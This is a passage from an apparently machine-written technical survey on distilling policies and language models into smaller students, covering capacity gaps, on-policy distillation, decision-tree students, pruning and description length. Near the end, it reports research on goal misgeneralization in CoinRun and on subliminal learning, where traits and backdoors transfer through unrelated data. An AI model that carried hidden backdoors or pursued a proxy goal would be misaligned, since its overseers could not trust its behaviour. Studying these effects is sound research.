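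One explanation of the effect uses a simple model. Suppose the true function is a sum of three independent patterns, each with a weight of 1. The teacher can use some of these patterns, but the squares of its weights may add up to at most 1. The student has the same limit and can use only the first pattern.

| Patterns the teacher uses | Teacher's weight on each | Teacher's error | Student's error |
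|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.08 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 1.48 |

A better teacher spreads its weight over patterns the student can't represent, and the student copies the reduced weight on the one pattern it has. The student could have used a weight of 1. Its poor result comes from what it was trained to copy, so it doesn't show the best a network of its size can do.

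*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) traces the idea of a capacity gap to Cho and Hariharan (2019), who found that distillation fails when the teacher's capacity is too far above the student's. To remedy this, they stopped the teacher's training early. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020) instead distilled the teacher into a medium-sized network, which they called a teacher assistant, and then distilled that into the student. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes current methods that also teach in stages, starting with a weak teacher and switching to stronger ones as the student improves.

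Busbridge and colleagues showed that size alone doesn't cause the gap. In a small synthetic task, training a teacher of fixed width on more data also made it worse for its student.

### Small students of reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long chains of thought or from larger teachers. A mixture of long and short examples, or of examples from large and small teachers, worked better than either kind alone.

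In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated earlier experiments and also compared each student with its own score before distillation, which earlier work had left out. On five mathematics benchmarks, most students got worse after training on the teacher's working, whichever teacher they had. Being too small to reason at length can't explain the drop, because these students scored better at the same size before distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues leave the cause open, though they saw smaller drops in runs with fewer weight updates.

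They then chose 15 other tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and let each student train on every problem its teacher had solved. The earlier work had kept only the problems that both teachers solved. When the two teachers differed in size, a capacity gap appeared in 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation reliably helped. When they differed in the length of their reasoning, it appeared in 2 of 10. If one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's. Most of the better teacher's advantage came from having solved more problems. Most of the results rest on single runs with small test sets.

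The best teacher can depend on the student's size. In *CAST* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 45.1 on six benchmarks before distillation, 48.7 after distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, and 48.1 after distillation from a 30-billion-parameter teacher. A 4-billion-parameter student started at 62.4, did not improve with the 8-billion-parameter teacher, and reached 64.6 with the 30-billion-parameter one.

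*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a student's best score rises with the teacher's size only until the teacher is about as large as the student. When two teachers had equal scores, the smaller one taught better. Busbridge and colleagues found instead that only the teacher's loss matters. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Busbridge and colleagues trained new models on ordinary text, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the Busbridge formula covers only that setting.

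### Training on the teacher's text or the student's own

On-policy distillation is the counterpart of DAgger for language models, and it trains the student on its own text. The student writes an answer, the teacher scores every token in it, and training raises or lowers each token's probability according to

log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token).

If the student gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is log 0.1 ≈ −2.3, and the word becomes less likely.

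In *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines applied the method to a student with 8 billion parameters. After training on 400,000 examples written by another model, the student scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 further problems raised the score to 70%. Thinking Machines extrapolates that the student would otherwise have needed about 2 million written examples to reach 70%, using 9 to 30 times as much compute. The company also cites results from the developers of the Qwen models, who reached 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation and 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning.

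The teacher that scored the student's answers also had 8 billion parameters, so the student was large enough from the start to copy it, and the score of 60% reflected its training so far. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using the student's own text, because a different, larger model had written the 400,000 examples.

A more controlled comparison found almost no difference between training on the student's own text and training on the teacher's. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar distilled teachers with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, changing only one setting at a time. The best average accuracy over three tasks was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Accuracy was 71% to 73% in every configuration that used the KL divergence from teacher to student, but ranged from 35% to 72% with the reverse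 direction, depending largely on the learning rate. Training on the student's text did help when the test versions of an arithmetic puzzle were harder than the training versions.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, tested a cheaper method. The student writes all its answers once, before training begins, and the teacher scores this fixed set. The method beat standard on-policy distillation for 14 of 17 pairs of student and teacher, and it was up to 11.4 times faster. These are average scores on four mathematics competitions for three of the pairs:

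| Student and teacher | Before distillation | With new answers throughout | With the initial answers only | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, from 4 billion | 9.0 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 47.5 |
| 4 billion, from 30 billion | 18.3 | 44.9 | 57.4 | 62.1 |
| 30 billion, from a mathematics specialist | 67.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

The student network with 4 billion parameters is large enough to earn 90% of its teacher's score with only one of the two methods.

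Zhao and colleagues link the difference to how similar the two models are before training. They measure similarity as the overlap between each model's 64 most likely next tokens at every position, which was 62.5% for the first two pairs in the table and 89.3% for the third. When the overlap is low, the student's answers tend to grow longer during training and to include text that the teacher would not have written, where the teacher's scores are unreliable. Answers at the start of training are usually shorter, so they have less room to diverge from what the teacher would write.

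### Why a good score is weaker evidence than agreement

Two models can have the same loss but make different predictions at every position. For example, in a test with two positions and two possible tokens at each, the teacher might give the correct token a probability of 0.9 at the first position and 0.1 at the second, while the student does the reverse. Both have an average loss of 1.20, but the most likely token differs at both positions. The student with 286 million parameters in the worked example would therefore show only that a network of that size can predict text with a loss of 2.40.

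Busbridge and colleagues trained students larger than their teachers, and some reached a lower loss than the teacher. Training these students on more distillation tokens raised their loss back towards the teacher's.

Benchmark scores also don't reliably show how closely a student matches its teacher. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), distillation made a student with 4 billion parameters more accurate but lowered the probability it gave to tokens that both it and the teacher had ranked first before training. Still, accuracy and similarity often rise together. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), a student with 7 billion parameters improved with one teacher as the two models' most likely tokens increasingly overlapped. It barely improved with another teacher, and the overlap stayed low or unstable.

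A score also depends on how many attempts the test allows. For example, a student could always solve half of the problems and never solve the rest, while its teacher has a 40% chance on every problem. With one attempt per problem, the student would win by 50% to 40%. With ten, the teacher would solve about 99% of the problems and the student still only 50%. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports cases in which distillation improved results with few attempts and worsened them with many.

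Small differences at each token also add up over a whole answer. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), on-policy distillation cut the average KL divergence per token from 0.47 to 0.23 for a model that answers questions about charts. At 0.23 per token, the divergence over a 100-token answer is 23, so the student would be e^23, or about ten billion, times as likely as the teacher to produce a typical student answer.

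## Decision trees, pruned networks and small networks trained directly

A student can be a decision tree instead of a neural network. Besides the six-parameter tree for cart-pole, Dahlin and colleagues copied their teacher into a "soft" tree. At each node, an ordinary tree tests one input and follows one branch, whereas a soft tree converts a weighted sum of all the inputs into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. The smallest soft tree with a mean score of 200 had 52 parameters, far more than the ordinary tree.

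On MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, a soft tree with 190 parameters came close to the return of the 1,419-parameter teacher. The ordinary trees that matched or slightly beat the teacher were larger, with 330 to 570 parameters.

Some model families give a worse bound than the trivial one, which is the size of the teacher itself. On a car-racing game played from images, Dahlin and colleagues also tried kernel machines, which choose an action by comparing the current image with stored examples. Several agreed with the teacher on every held-out image. But on the full set of three tracks, even the most compact stored about 1,000 images of 96 × 96 pixels, or more than 9 million numbers, while the teacher has only about 134,000 parameters.

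### How VIPER copies a policy into a tree

The best-known method for copying policies into trees is VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted trees because software can prove facts about a tree's behaviour far more quickly than about a network's. VIPER adds a weighting step to DAgger:

1. Let the teacher play and record its action in each state.
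2. Draw a training sample from all the states recorded so far, choosing each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a). This is the difference between the teacher's value for the state and its value for the worst action there.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
4. Let the tree play, have the teacher label the states it reaches, and add them to the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the best tree.

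The weighting in step 2 concentrates the tree's tests on states where a wrong action loses a lot of reward. Suppose the two actions are worth 100 and 99.5 in one state, and 100 and 5 in another, where the pole is about to fall. The weights are 0.5 and 95, so the second state is 190 times as likely to enter the sample.

On Atari Pong, the smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, while the smallest from plain DAgger had 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, the VIPER tree had 127 nodes and the DAgger tree had 3,459. These trees take seven numbers as input, such as the ball's position and speed, whereas the teacher takes the screen image, so the node counts exclude the computation needed to locate the ball.

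The weighting also makes the tree a less faithful copy of the teacher. Bastani and colleagues describe a problem in which one policy differs from the teacher at a single step and earns no return, while another differs at almost every step and earns nearly the full return. VIPER's weights favour the second policy.

Bastani and colleagues also tested a 31-node tree and its teacher network on a simplified Pong, where both scored a perfect 250. They then used a proof tool to find a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. The network didn't fail from that position. They repaired the tree by adding one node and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

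VIPER's tree sizes are only upper bounds. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that smaller trees can perform as well. The size needed also depends on what each node can test. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) let each node test the difference between two inputs, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. With 64 nodes, these trees matched or beat the teacher on six of eight Atari games, while trees of the same size that tested only single inputs performed far worse. Kohler and colleagues also found that VIPER's weighting made little difference on Pong, possibly because their trees used these richer tests.

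### Comparing families as programs

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared families of students directly in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled networks into about 40,000 students, which were linear policies, trees with single-input tests, trees with two-input tests, and small networks. They rewrote each student as plain Python without loops or array operations, then measured its size in bytes and its running time.

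One example is a linear policy for MountainCar. It computes a score for each of the three actions from the car's position x and speed v, and takes the action with the highest score:

- left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- no push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The three formulas have nine coefficients in total, but six are enough. Only the differences between scores affect the choice, so subtracting the "right" formula from all three reduces that formula to zero without changing the choice.

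When Kohler and colleagues measured the policies as ordinary saved objects, students of the same family were nearly the same size however many parameters they had. The sizes differed once the policies were rewritten as plain Python, and networks could then take fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters.

No family was best on every task. A network had the best combination of size and return on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, while a tree had the best combination on Pong. No student solved the Atari game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs even after software has located the objects on the screen.

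### Trees with at most 1,024 leaves

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, used the 2024 method to copy ten teachers into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. These are the average returns on six of the tasks:

| Task | Inputs | Teacher | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | −101 | −102 |
| Pendulum | 3 | −174 | −207 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 | 355 |
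| LunarLander | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees matched their teachers on MountainCar and Swimmer but fell far short on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, two simulated running robots. The MountainCar tree never grew beyond 340 leaves, even when Ringer and Tokic allowed 2,048. The LunarLander tree outscored its teacher, as some of the small Atari students did.

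They then pruned the trees. One step merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour. Their main method, which does change behaviour, counts how often the policy visits each node, removes a batch of the least-visited ones and runs the pruned tree again. If the return falls too far, it undoes the change and tries removing half the batch.

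On a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the 1,024-leaf tree earned 90% of the teacher's return, the 126-leaf tree 62%, and the 32-leaf tree 78%. Returns varied a lot between episodes, so part of the 32-leaf tree's lead over the 126-leaf tree may be chance. Even so, as with the adders, a search that tried smaller and smaller trees and stopped at the first failure could have missed the 32-leaf tree.

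### Why smooth control is hard for trees

Each leaf of an ordinary tree gives one fixed action, so a tree has to approximate a smooth policy with steps. Suppose the teacher's action is the average of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the tree must stay within ε of it everywhere. A leaf covers a box of states. The average varies across a box by the mean length of its sides, which can therefore be at most 2ε, so the box's volume is at most (2ε)ⁿ. The boxes have to fill the whole space, so the tree needs at least

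(1 / 2ε)ⁿ leaves.

For ε = 0.05, the tree has 1,000 leaves with three inputs and 10,000 with four. A single network unit with n weights and zero bias computes the average exactly.

Walker2d has 17 inputs and six motors. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves makes ten tests before it outputs an action, so no single decision can use all 17 inputs. But real gaits cover only a small part of the state space, so trees can do better than this worst case. Bastani and colleagues copied a HalfCheetah policy into a tree with 9,757 nodes that earned 96% of its return, but that teacher scored only 4,189. Kohler and colleagues' 2024 trees also matched their teacher on HalfCheetah but failed on Walker2d, so the evidence that trees are limited is stronger for Walker2d.

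Trees are better suited than networks to rules based on thresholds. A tree can express "if the ball is past this line" with one test, while a network needs large weights to make its output change that sharply. A tree also needs no parameters for irrelevant inputs, whereas a fully connected first layer has weights for every input. The Atari game Breakout has 452 inputs in Kohler and colleagues' 2025 study, so a fully connected first layer of 16 units has 7,232 weights.

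### Pruning a trained network

Pruning shrinks a network by removing weights, usually those closest to zero. In *PoPS*, Livne and Cohen (2020) first train a large teacher, then gradually prune a copy of it. After each cut, they retrain the copy on the teacher's outputs, using the KL divergence as the loss. When they can prune no further, they count the weights left in each layer, build a new, fully connected network with about that many, and distill the teacher into it. Then they start pruning again.

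| Task | Teacher's parameters | Final network | Average score | Required score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 100,000 | 249 | 199.96 | 195 |
| Lunar Lander | 9,000 | 66 | 249 | 200 |
| Pong | 1.6 million | 15,000 | 18.9 | 18 |
| Pacman | 1.6 million | 4,000 | 2,050 | 1,800 |

Livne and Cohen also pruned networks that kept learning from the game instead of from the teacher's play. On cart-pole, these networks passed with 50,000 parameters but failed with 40,000. They did not fail for lack of capacity, since the 249-parameter network passed.

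The Lunar Lander result is close to the size of a linear policy, which would have 36 parameters for the task's eight inputs and four actions.

Other work prunes networks during reinforcement learning, without a teacher. *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Graesser, Evci and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Atari games and simulated robots. Pruning could usually remove 80% to 90% of the weights with little loss of return, although on Q\*bert no method matched the full network at any level of pruning. In almost every task, a pruned network did better than a narrower, fully connected one with the same number of weights.

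That comparison slightly favors the pruned network, because its description also has to record which weights remain. If 10% of the weights remain, an efficient code for their positions takes about 4.7 bits per remaining weight. This makes the description 15% longer when each weight takes 32 bits and 59% longer when each takes 8.

Training a network that is sparse from the start is harder. *RLx2* (2022) attributes this to the training targets, which keep changing because they come from the network's own value estimates. Changing the connections during training can help. Sokar, Mocanu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Dynamic Sparse Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, halving the number of parameters and getting higher returns than with full networks.

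The "lottery ticket" hypothesis holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that could have trained just as well alone. In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) found that networks trained to imitate an expert could be pruned further without losing performance than networks trained by reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning requires more freedom in the weights. If so, distillation should produce smaller networks than reinforcement learning can. Vischer and colleagues also found that the choice of connections mattered more than the initial weights, and that pruning cut off inputs irrelevant to the task.

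### Training a small network from the start

Many reinforcement learning methods train an actor network, which chooses actions, together with a critic network, which estimates future reward. Only the actor is needed after training, but programmers usually make both networks the same size. *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* (Mysore, El Mabsout and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the actor could be smaller.

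In the first task, the agent observes its distance from a goal and the best action equals that distance, so one weight is enough. A one-unit actor failed to learn this with any of the five training algorithms tested when the critic also had one unit, but learned it consistently when the critic had two hidden layers of 16 units.

On eight harder tasks, Mysore and colleagues first found the smallest equal-sized actor and critic that stayed within about 10% of a target return. Then they kept the critic at that size and shrank the actor further. This second step removed 77% of the actor's weights on average over all nine tasks, and up to 99%. In one version of Pong, it shrank the actor from 4,867 parameters to 67. In a few cases, such as a four-legged robot trained with PPO, it removed nothing.

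These sizes depend heavily on the training algorithm. To swing up and balance a pendulum, PPO needed an actor with 17,153 parameters, which scored −194. Another algorithm, DDPG, trained a 41-parameter actor that scored −159. The pendulum is also a good example of smooth control, since Ringer and Tokic's tree scored −207 on a later version of the task.

### Linear and evolved policies

A linear policy for HalfCheetah has 17 × 6 = 102 weights. Kohler and colleagues (2025) credit Mania and colleagues (2018) with showing that linear policies can solve simulated-robot tasks. Mania's group found such policies by random search over the weights. When Kohler and colleagues distilled robot teachers into linear policies, trees and small networks, the students earned lower returns on average than the teachers. So a family of models can contain a good policy for a task without containing a good copy of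 a particular teacher.

Evolutionary methods change a population of networks at random and keep the best performers. Graesser and colleagues describe work by Gaier and Ha (2019), who evolved networks that can solve tasks when every connection has the same, randomly chosen weight. A description of such a network must include the single weight value and a list of the connections. For example, if the network had 32 units, identifying each unit would take 5 bits, so naming both ends of 40 connections would take 40 × 10 = 400 bits.

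### Which routes copy the teacher

Merging identical leaves in a tree preserves the policy exactly, as does removing the redundant hidden units in a network described in the section on proofs. Distillation into trees and pruning with a teacher's outputs both try to reproduce the teacher's behaviour but allow errors. VIPER, Livne and Cohen, and Ringer and Tokic all use return to measure whether a student is good enough. The sizes of their students are therefore upper bounds on the size needed to reproduce the teacher's policy only if a separate test shows that the actions match.

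Small actor networks, networks pruned while they learn from reward, and policies found by random search or evolution are not trained to match a teacher, so their sizes show only how simple a good policy for the task can be.

### One rule counted three ways

Suppose that in a Pong-like game, the ball's height b and the paddle's height p are whole numbers from 0 to 15. The policy moves the paddle up when b > p and otherwise keeps it still.

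A tree that tests one input at a time has to follow the diagonal b = p in steps. It checks whether b < 1 (stay), then p < 1 (up), then b < 2 (stay), and so on up to p < 15, which takes 30 tests and 31 leaves. No smaller tree reproduces the policy. Each leaf covers a rectangle of states, and any rectangle that contains two states with equal heights, such as (2, 2) and (5, 5), also contains one where the ball is higher, so the action is up instead of stay. The 16 states with equal heights therefore need 16 separate leaves. By the same argument, the 15 states where the ball is exactly one step higher need 15 more.

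Each of the 30 tests takes 1 bit to name the input and 4 for the threshold, which makes 150 bits. Another 61 bits mark which of the 61 nodes are tests and which are leaves, and 31 bits give the actions. The total is 242 bits.

A network with no hidden layer needs two weights and a bias, since it can move up when 1·b − 1·p + 0 > 0. At 32 bits each, these three parameters take 96 bits. Written as code, the rule is `b>p`, which takes three characters, or 24 bits.

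| Form | Size in its own units | Compact format | As a Python expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 30 tests | 242 bits | 433 characters, 3,464 bits |
| One-layer network | 3 parameters | 96 bits | 11 characters, 88 bits |
| Code | 1 comparison | 24 bits | 3 characters, 24 bits |

The tree's 30 tests and the network's three parameters are different units, so their ratio of 10 doesn't show how much larger the tree is. Measured in bits, the tree is 2.5 times as long as the network in the compact formats and 39 times as long in Python.

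The tree is shorter than the network if the policy instead moves up only when b is at least 8 and p is at most 2. The tree needs two tests, or 18 bits. A network without a hidden layer can't represent this rule, because no straight line separates the states where the policy moves up from the others. A network with two hidden ReLU units can, but it needs nine parameters, or 288 bits.

The compact formats leave out c_F, the length of a program that runs models from family F. If L_F(f) is the length of the shortest description of f found in that family, then the Kolmogorov complexity satisfies

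K(f) ≤ min over F of [L_F(f) + c_F].

Each family gives a valid upper bound, so the smallest of these bounds is the tightest. Trying another family may lower it but can't raise it. Writing every policy in Python makes c_F the same for every family.

Cart-pole shows how much the choice of model family can matter. At 32 bits per number, Livne and Cohen's 249-parameter network takes 7,968 bits and Dahlin and colleagues' soft tree takes 1,664. Dahlin and colleagues' ordinary tree takes 113 bits: 34 for each of its three tests (2 to name the input and 32 for the threshold), 7 for its structure and 4 for its actions. A search limited to networks would have given a bound about 70 times as large, though this comparison is based on the policies' scores, not on whether they choose the same actions.

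## Agreement on states outside the distillation data

A student that chooses its teacher's action in every tested state may still choose differently elsewhere. The student-size bound covers only the teacher's behaviour on the kind of states used in the test because, in the notation of the first section, N(π; F, μ, d, ε) depends on the policy π only through its outputs on states that the distribution μ can produce. If two teachers with different objectives act alike on all of those states, one student reproduces both there, and the bound is the same for both.

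### A coin in a corridor

In one example, an agent and a coin are in a corridor of ten cells, numbered from left to right. The agent observes its own cell a and the coin's cell c, and it moves one cell left or right at each step until it reaches the coin. In training, the coin is always in cell 10, and the agent starts in one of cells 1 to 9.

One teacher always moves right, which takes one parameter, a positive bias. Another moves toward the coin, going right when c − a > 0, where c is the coin's position and a is the agent's. This takes two weights, 1 on c and −1 on a. Because c is always 10 in training, both teachers move right in every training state. A one-parameter student matches either teacher on those states, so the bound is one parameter for both.

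Now put the coin and the agent in different cells at random. Of the 90 possible arrangements, 45 have the coin to the agent's right. The two teachers agree on those and disagree on the other 45. The table compares three students with the coin-seeking teacher:

| Student's rule | Parameters | Agreement in training | Agreement with random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 1 | 100% | 50% |
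| Go right if the coin is in cells 6 to 10 | 2 | 100% | 78% |
| Go right if the coin is to the agent's right | 2 | 100% | 100% |

A student with enough capacity to copy the teacher can still learn a different policy. Suppose the student has one weight for each of the teacher's two inputs, both weights start at zero, and it trains on the coin-seeking teacher's actions with the cross-entropy loss. Both inputs are positive in every training state and the teacher always moves right in those states, so every training step raises both weights. The student ends up with two positive weights, so it agrees with the teacher in every training state but goes right regardless of where the coin is.

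Training a student to match the teacher's probabilities instead of its actions can improve agreement on states outside the distillation data. Suppose the coin-seeking teacher moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^(a − c)), where a is the agent's cell and c is the coin's, and the coin is always in cell 10 during training. The probability is then 0.9999 in cell 1 and 0.73 in cell 9, so a student with only a bias can't match it. A student with two weights and no bias must satisfy 10w_c + a·w_a = 10 − a in every training state. The only solution is w_c = 1 and w_a = −1, which copies the teacher everywhere. But if the student also has a bias b, the training states require only that w_a = −1 and 10w_c + b = 10. One solution is w_c = 0 and b = 10, which makes the student head for cell 10 wherever the coin is.

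Including a few states with the coin on the left in the distillation data may not change the bound. *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on training language models to judge answers, considers a shortcut that differs from the correct rule on a small fraction ε of the training examples. Switching from the shortcut to the correct rule improves the imitation loss by only about ε, which is easily lost among other effects. If the coin is to the left in 2% of the corridor's distillation states, a student that always goes right still agrees with the coin-seeking teacher on 98%. That student passes a 95% standard, so the bound stays at one parameter.

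### CoinRun

The video game CoinRun has the same ambiguity. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dealt with the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

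The score alone can hide this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coins, compared with 55.50% for a policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping. The corridor shows why the gap is so small. An agent that starts in cell 1 and always goes right reaches the coin wherever it is, so the two policies differ only in states with the coin behind the agent. In one such state, Armstrong and colleagues' agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

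Moving the coin rules out "go to the coin" but not alternatives such as "go to the wall". To test that alternative, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. The critic, which estimates future reward, instead gave its highest values just before the wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The actor and the critic shared most of their network and trained on the same levels, but they learned different proxies for the coin.

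Features other than position can also stand in for the goal. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues placed a maze's goal at random within a region in one corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy for the goal until that region was quite large.

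The 2% result complicates a search over student sizes. If a teacher trained this way does seek the coin, seeking the coin and going right probably require different actions in less than 2% of the states it visits, since most of the steps in those unusual levels also lead right. A student could therefore ignore the coin and still agree with its teacher on about 98% of the distillation states.

A student that misses a moved coin may be pursuing a different goal, or it may just be playing badly in unfamiliar levels. Langosco and colleagues formally define the difference by comparing how likely the agent's path would be if it were heading towards some goal with how likely it would be if it were following an arbitrary fixed rule. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent, while a path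 that mostly wandered had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Distilling agents that may have the wrong goal

No published study seems to have distilled a CoinRun agent into a smaller network and then moved the coin. Some related experiments suggest that a student's goal depends on how varied its distillation states are.

*Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distilled several experts, each trained on different levels of a pole-balancing task, into one student. Four levels were enough for the student to ignore confounding features, but it needed more to match the individual experts' average score on new levels.

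*Representation Convergence* (2025) explains a similar effect with another coin example. One policy trains on levels where the coin is on the right when the background is red and on the left when it is cyan, so the policy can use the colour to find the coin. A second policy trains on levels where colour and position are unrelated. If each policy also trains to match the other, the colour rule fails on the second policy's levels, which pushes both policies towards relying on the coin itself. A student distilled from one CoinRun teacher's play has no such pressure, because the coin is always in the same place.

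Students can also do better than their teachers in new environments. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* proves a bound on performance in unseen environments, which favours distilling on as much data from the training environments as possible and combining several students. In its experiments, a combination of students distilled on varied data did significantly better than the original agent, so these students can't have been exact copies of it, and neither can the Atari students that outscored their teachers.

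*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree without a teacher on a grid world where the goal is always in the top right corner. People can inspect the tree's tests, which also helps them detect goal misgeneralization, where a policy learns the wrong goal. Another policy solved versions of the task with the goal and the dangerous squares in random places.

### Who generates the states

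Distillation states also determine how a student behaves after its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues trained a linear steering controller for a racing game to copy a human driver. Its input was a 25 × 19 colour image, so it had about 1,400 weights. When all the data came from the human's driving, more laps didn't reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were very similar and contained few examples of how to recover. With DAgger, the student drives and the teacher labels the states it reaches. After 15 rounds of this training, the controller never fell off. Whether 1,400 weights were enough to stay on the track therefore depended on the states used for training.

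The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. Its play contained no examples of standing right in front of one, and students trained on that play often got stuck there. Students trained with DAgger got stuck too, but then received labels for those states and learned to get free.

A mistake does less harm if the teacher's policy could recover from it. Suppose a student errs with probability ε on the states it reaches itself, and each error adds at most u to the later cost even if the teacher takes over immediately. Ross and colleagues prove that the total extra cost over T steps is then at most uTε. If one wrong action can ruin the whole episode, u may be as large as T, and the bound becomes T²ε, as in the first section.

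However, DAgger can't distinguish the two teachers in the corridor. With the coin in cell 10, no mistake by the student can put the agent to the right of the coin. Letting the student act changes which states it reaches within a level, but not the coin's position.

In Czarnecki and colleagues' grid worlds, students trained on the states they visited themselves matched the teacher much better over the whole grid than students trained on the states the teacher visited. Each student stored separate action preferences for every cell, so the results isolate the effect of the choice of training states but can't show how that effect varies with network size.

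Czarnecki and colleagues prove that training can cycle without ever converging if a student learns from its own states and from the game's rewards at the same time. In their example, the student has only one parameter for two states that require different behaviour. A small student is more likely than a large one to have to share parameters in this way, and its failure could easily look like a lack of capacity. They also show that adding a term to the reward restores convergence.

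The states can also come from runs in which the teacher and the student both choose actions. In Ross and colleagues' best Mario runs, the teacher's share of the actions halved with each round. The average distance was 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the teacher acted only in the first round. For language models, *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) draws each token from (1 − γ) × the student's distribution + γ × the teacher's. With γ = 0.1, about ten tokens in a 100-token text come from the teacher, so the text is less likely to drift far from what the teacher would write.

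Drifting can do real damage. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes students that trained on their own text and learned to favour the answers that the teacher scored highly. When they then wrote freely, they produced a narrow set of pathological answers. One of the teachers had given its best scores to overlong, repetitive text. A teacher can label any state, but its output may be arbitrary in states far from its own training, and a student that imitates the teacher closely will copy that output too.

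### Disagreement against student size

No one seems to have plotted how much distilled policies disagree with their teachers on states outside the distillation data as student size varies. Such a graph would show how far small students can be trusted on those states. The closest results are Spigler's from Procgen, where larger students earned higher returns on new levels. But those tests, like the ones on unfamiliar drones and radio networks, measured performance instead of agreement with the teacher.

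*Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) proposes counting the inputs in a test set on which student and teacher agree, but disagree after a small perturbation of size ε or less. The number of these "adversarial disagreement examples" indicates how robust the copy is. The paper deals with image classifiers, but the same count would work for policies and could be plotted against student size.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

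In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case where agreement on one kind of data carried over to a quite different kind. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, which never mentioned cats. A second copy of the same model, trained on these numbers, sometimes showed a preference for cats too. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that later work found capabilities and backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger) can transfer in the same way.

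The usual explanation rests on shared starting weights. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and the teacher then moves a small distance δ. For an input x, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the outputs. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. One step of training on the squared error moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The product of this step with δ is

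δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

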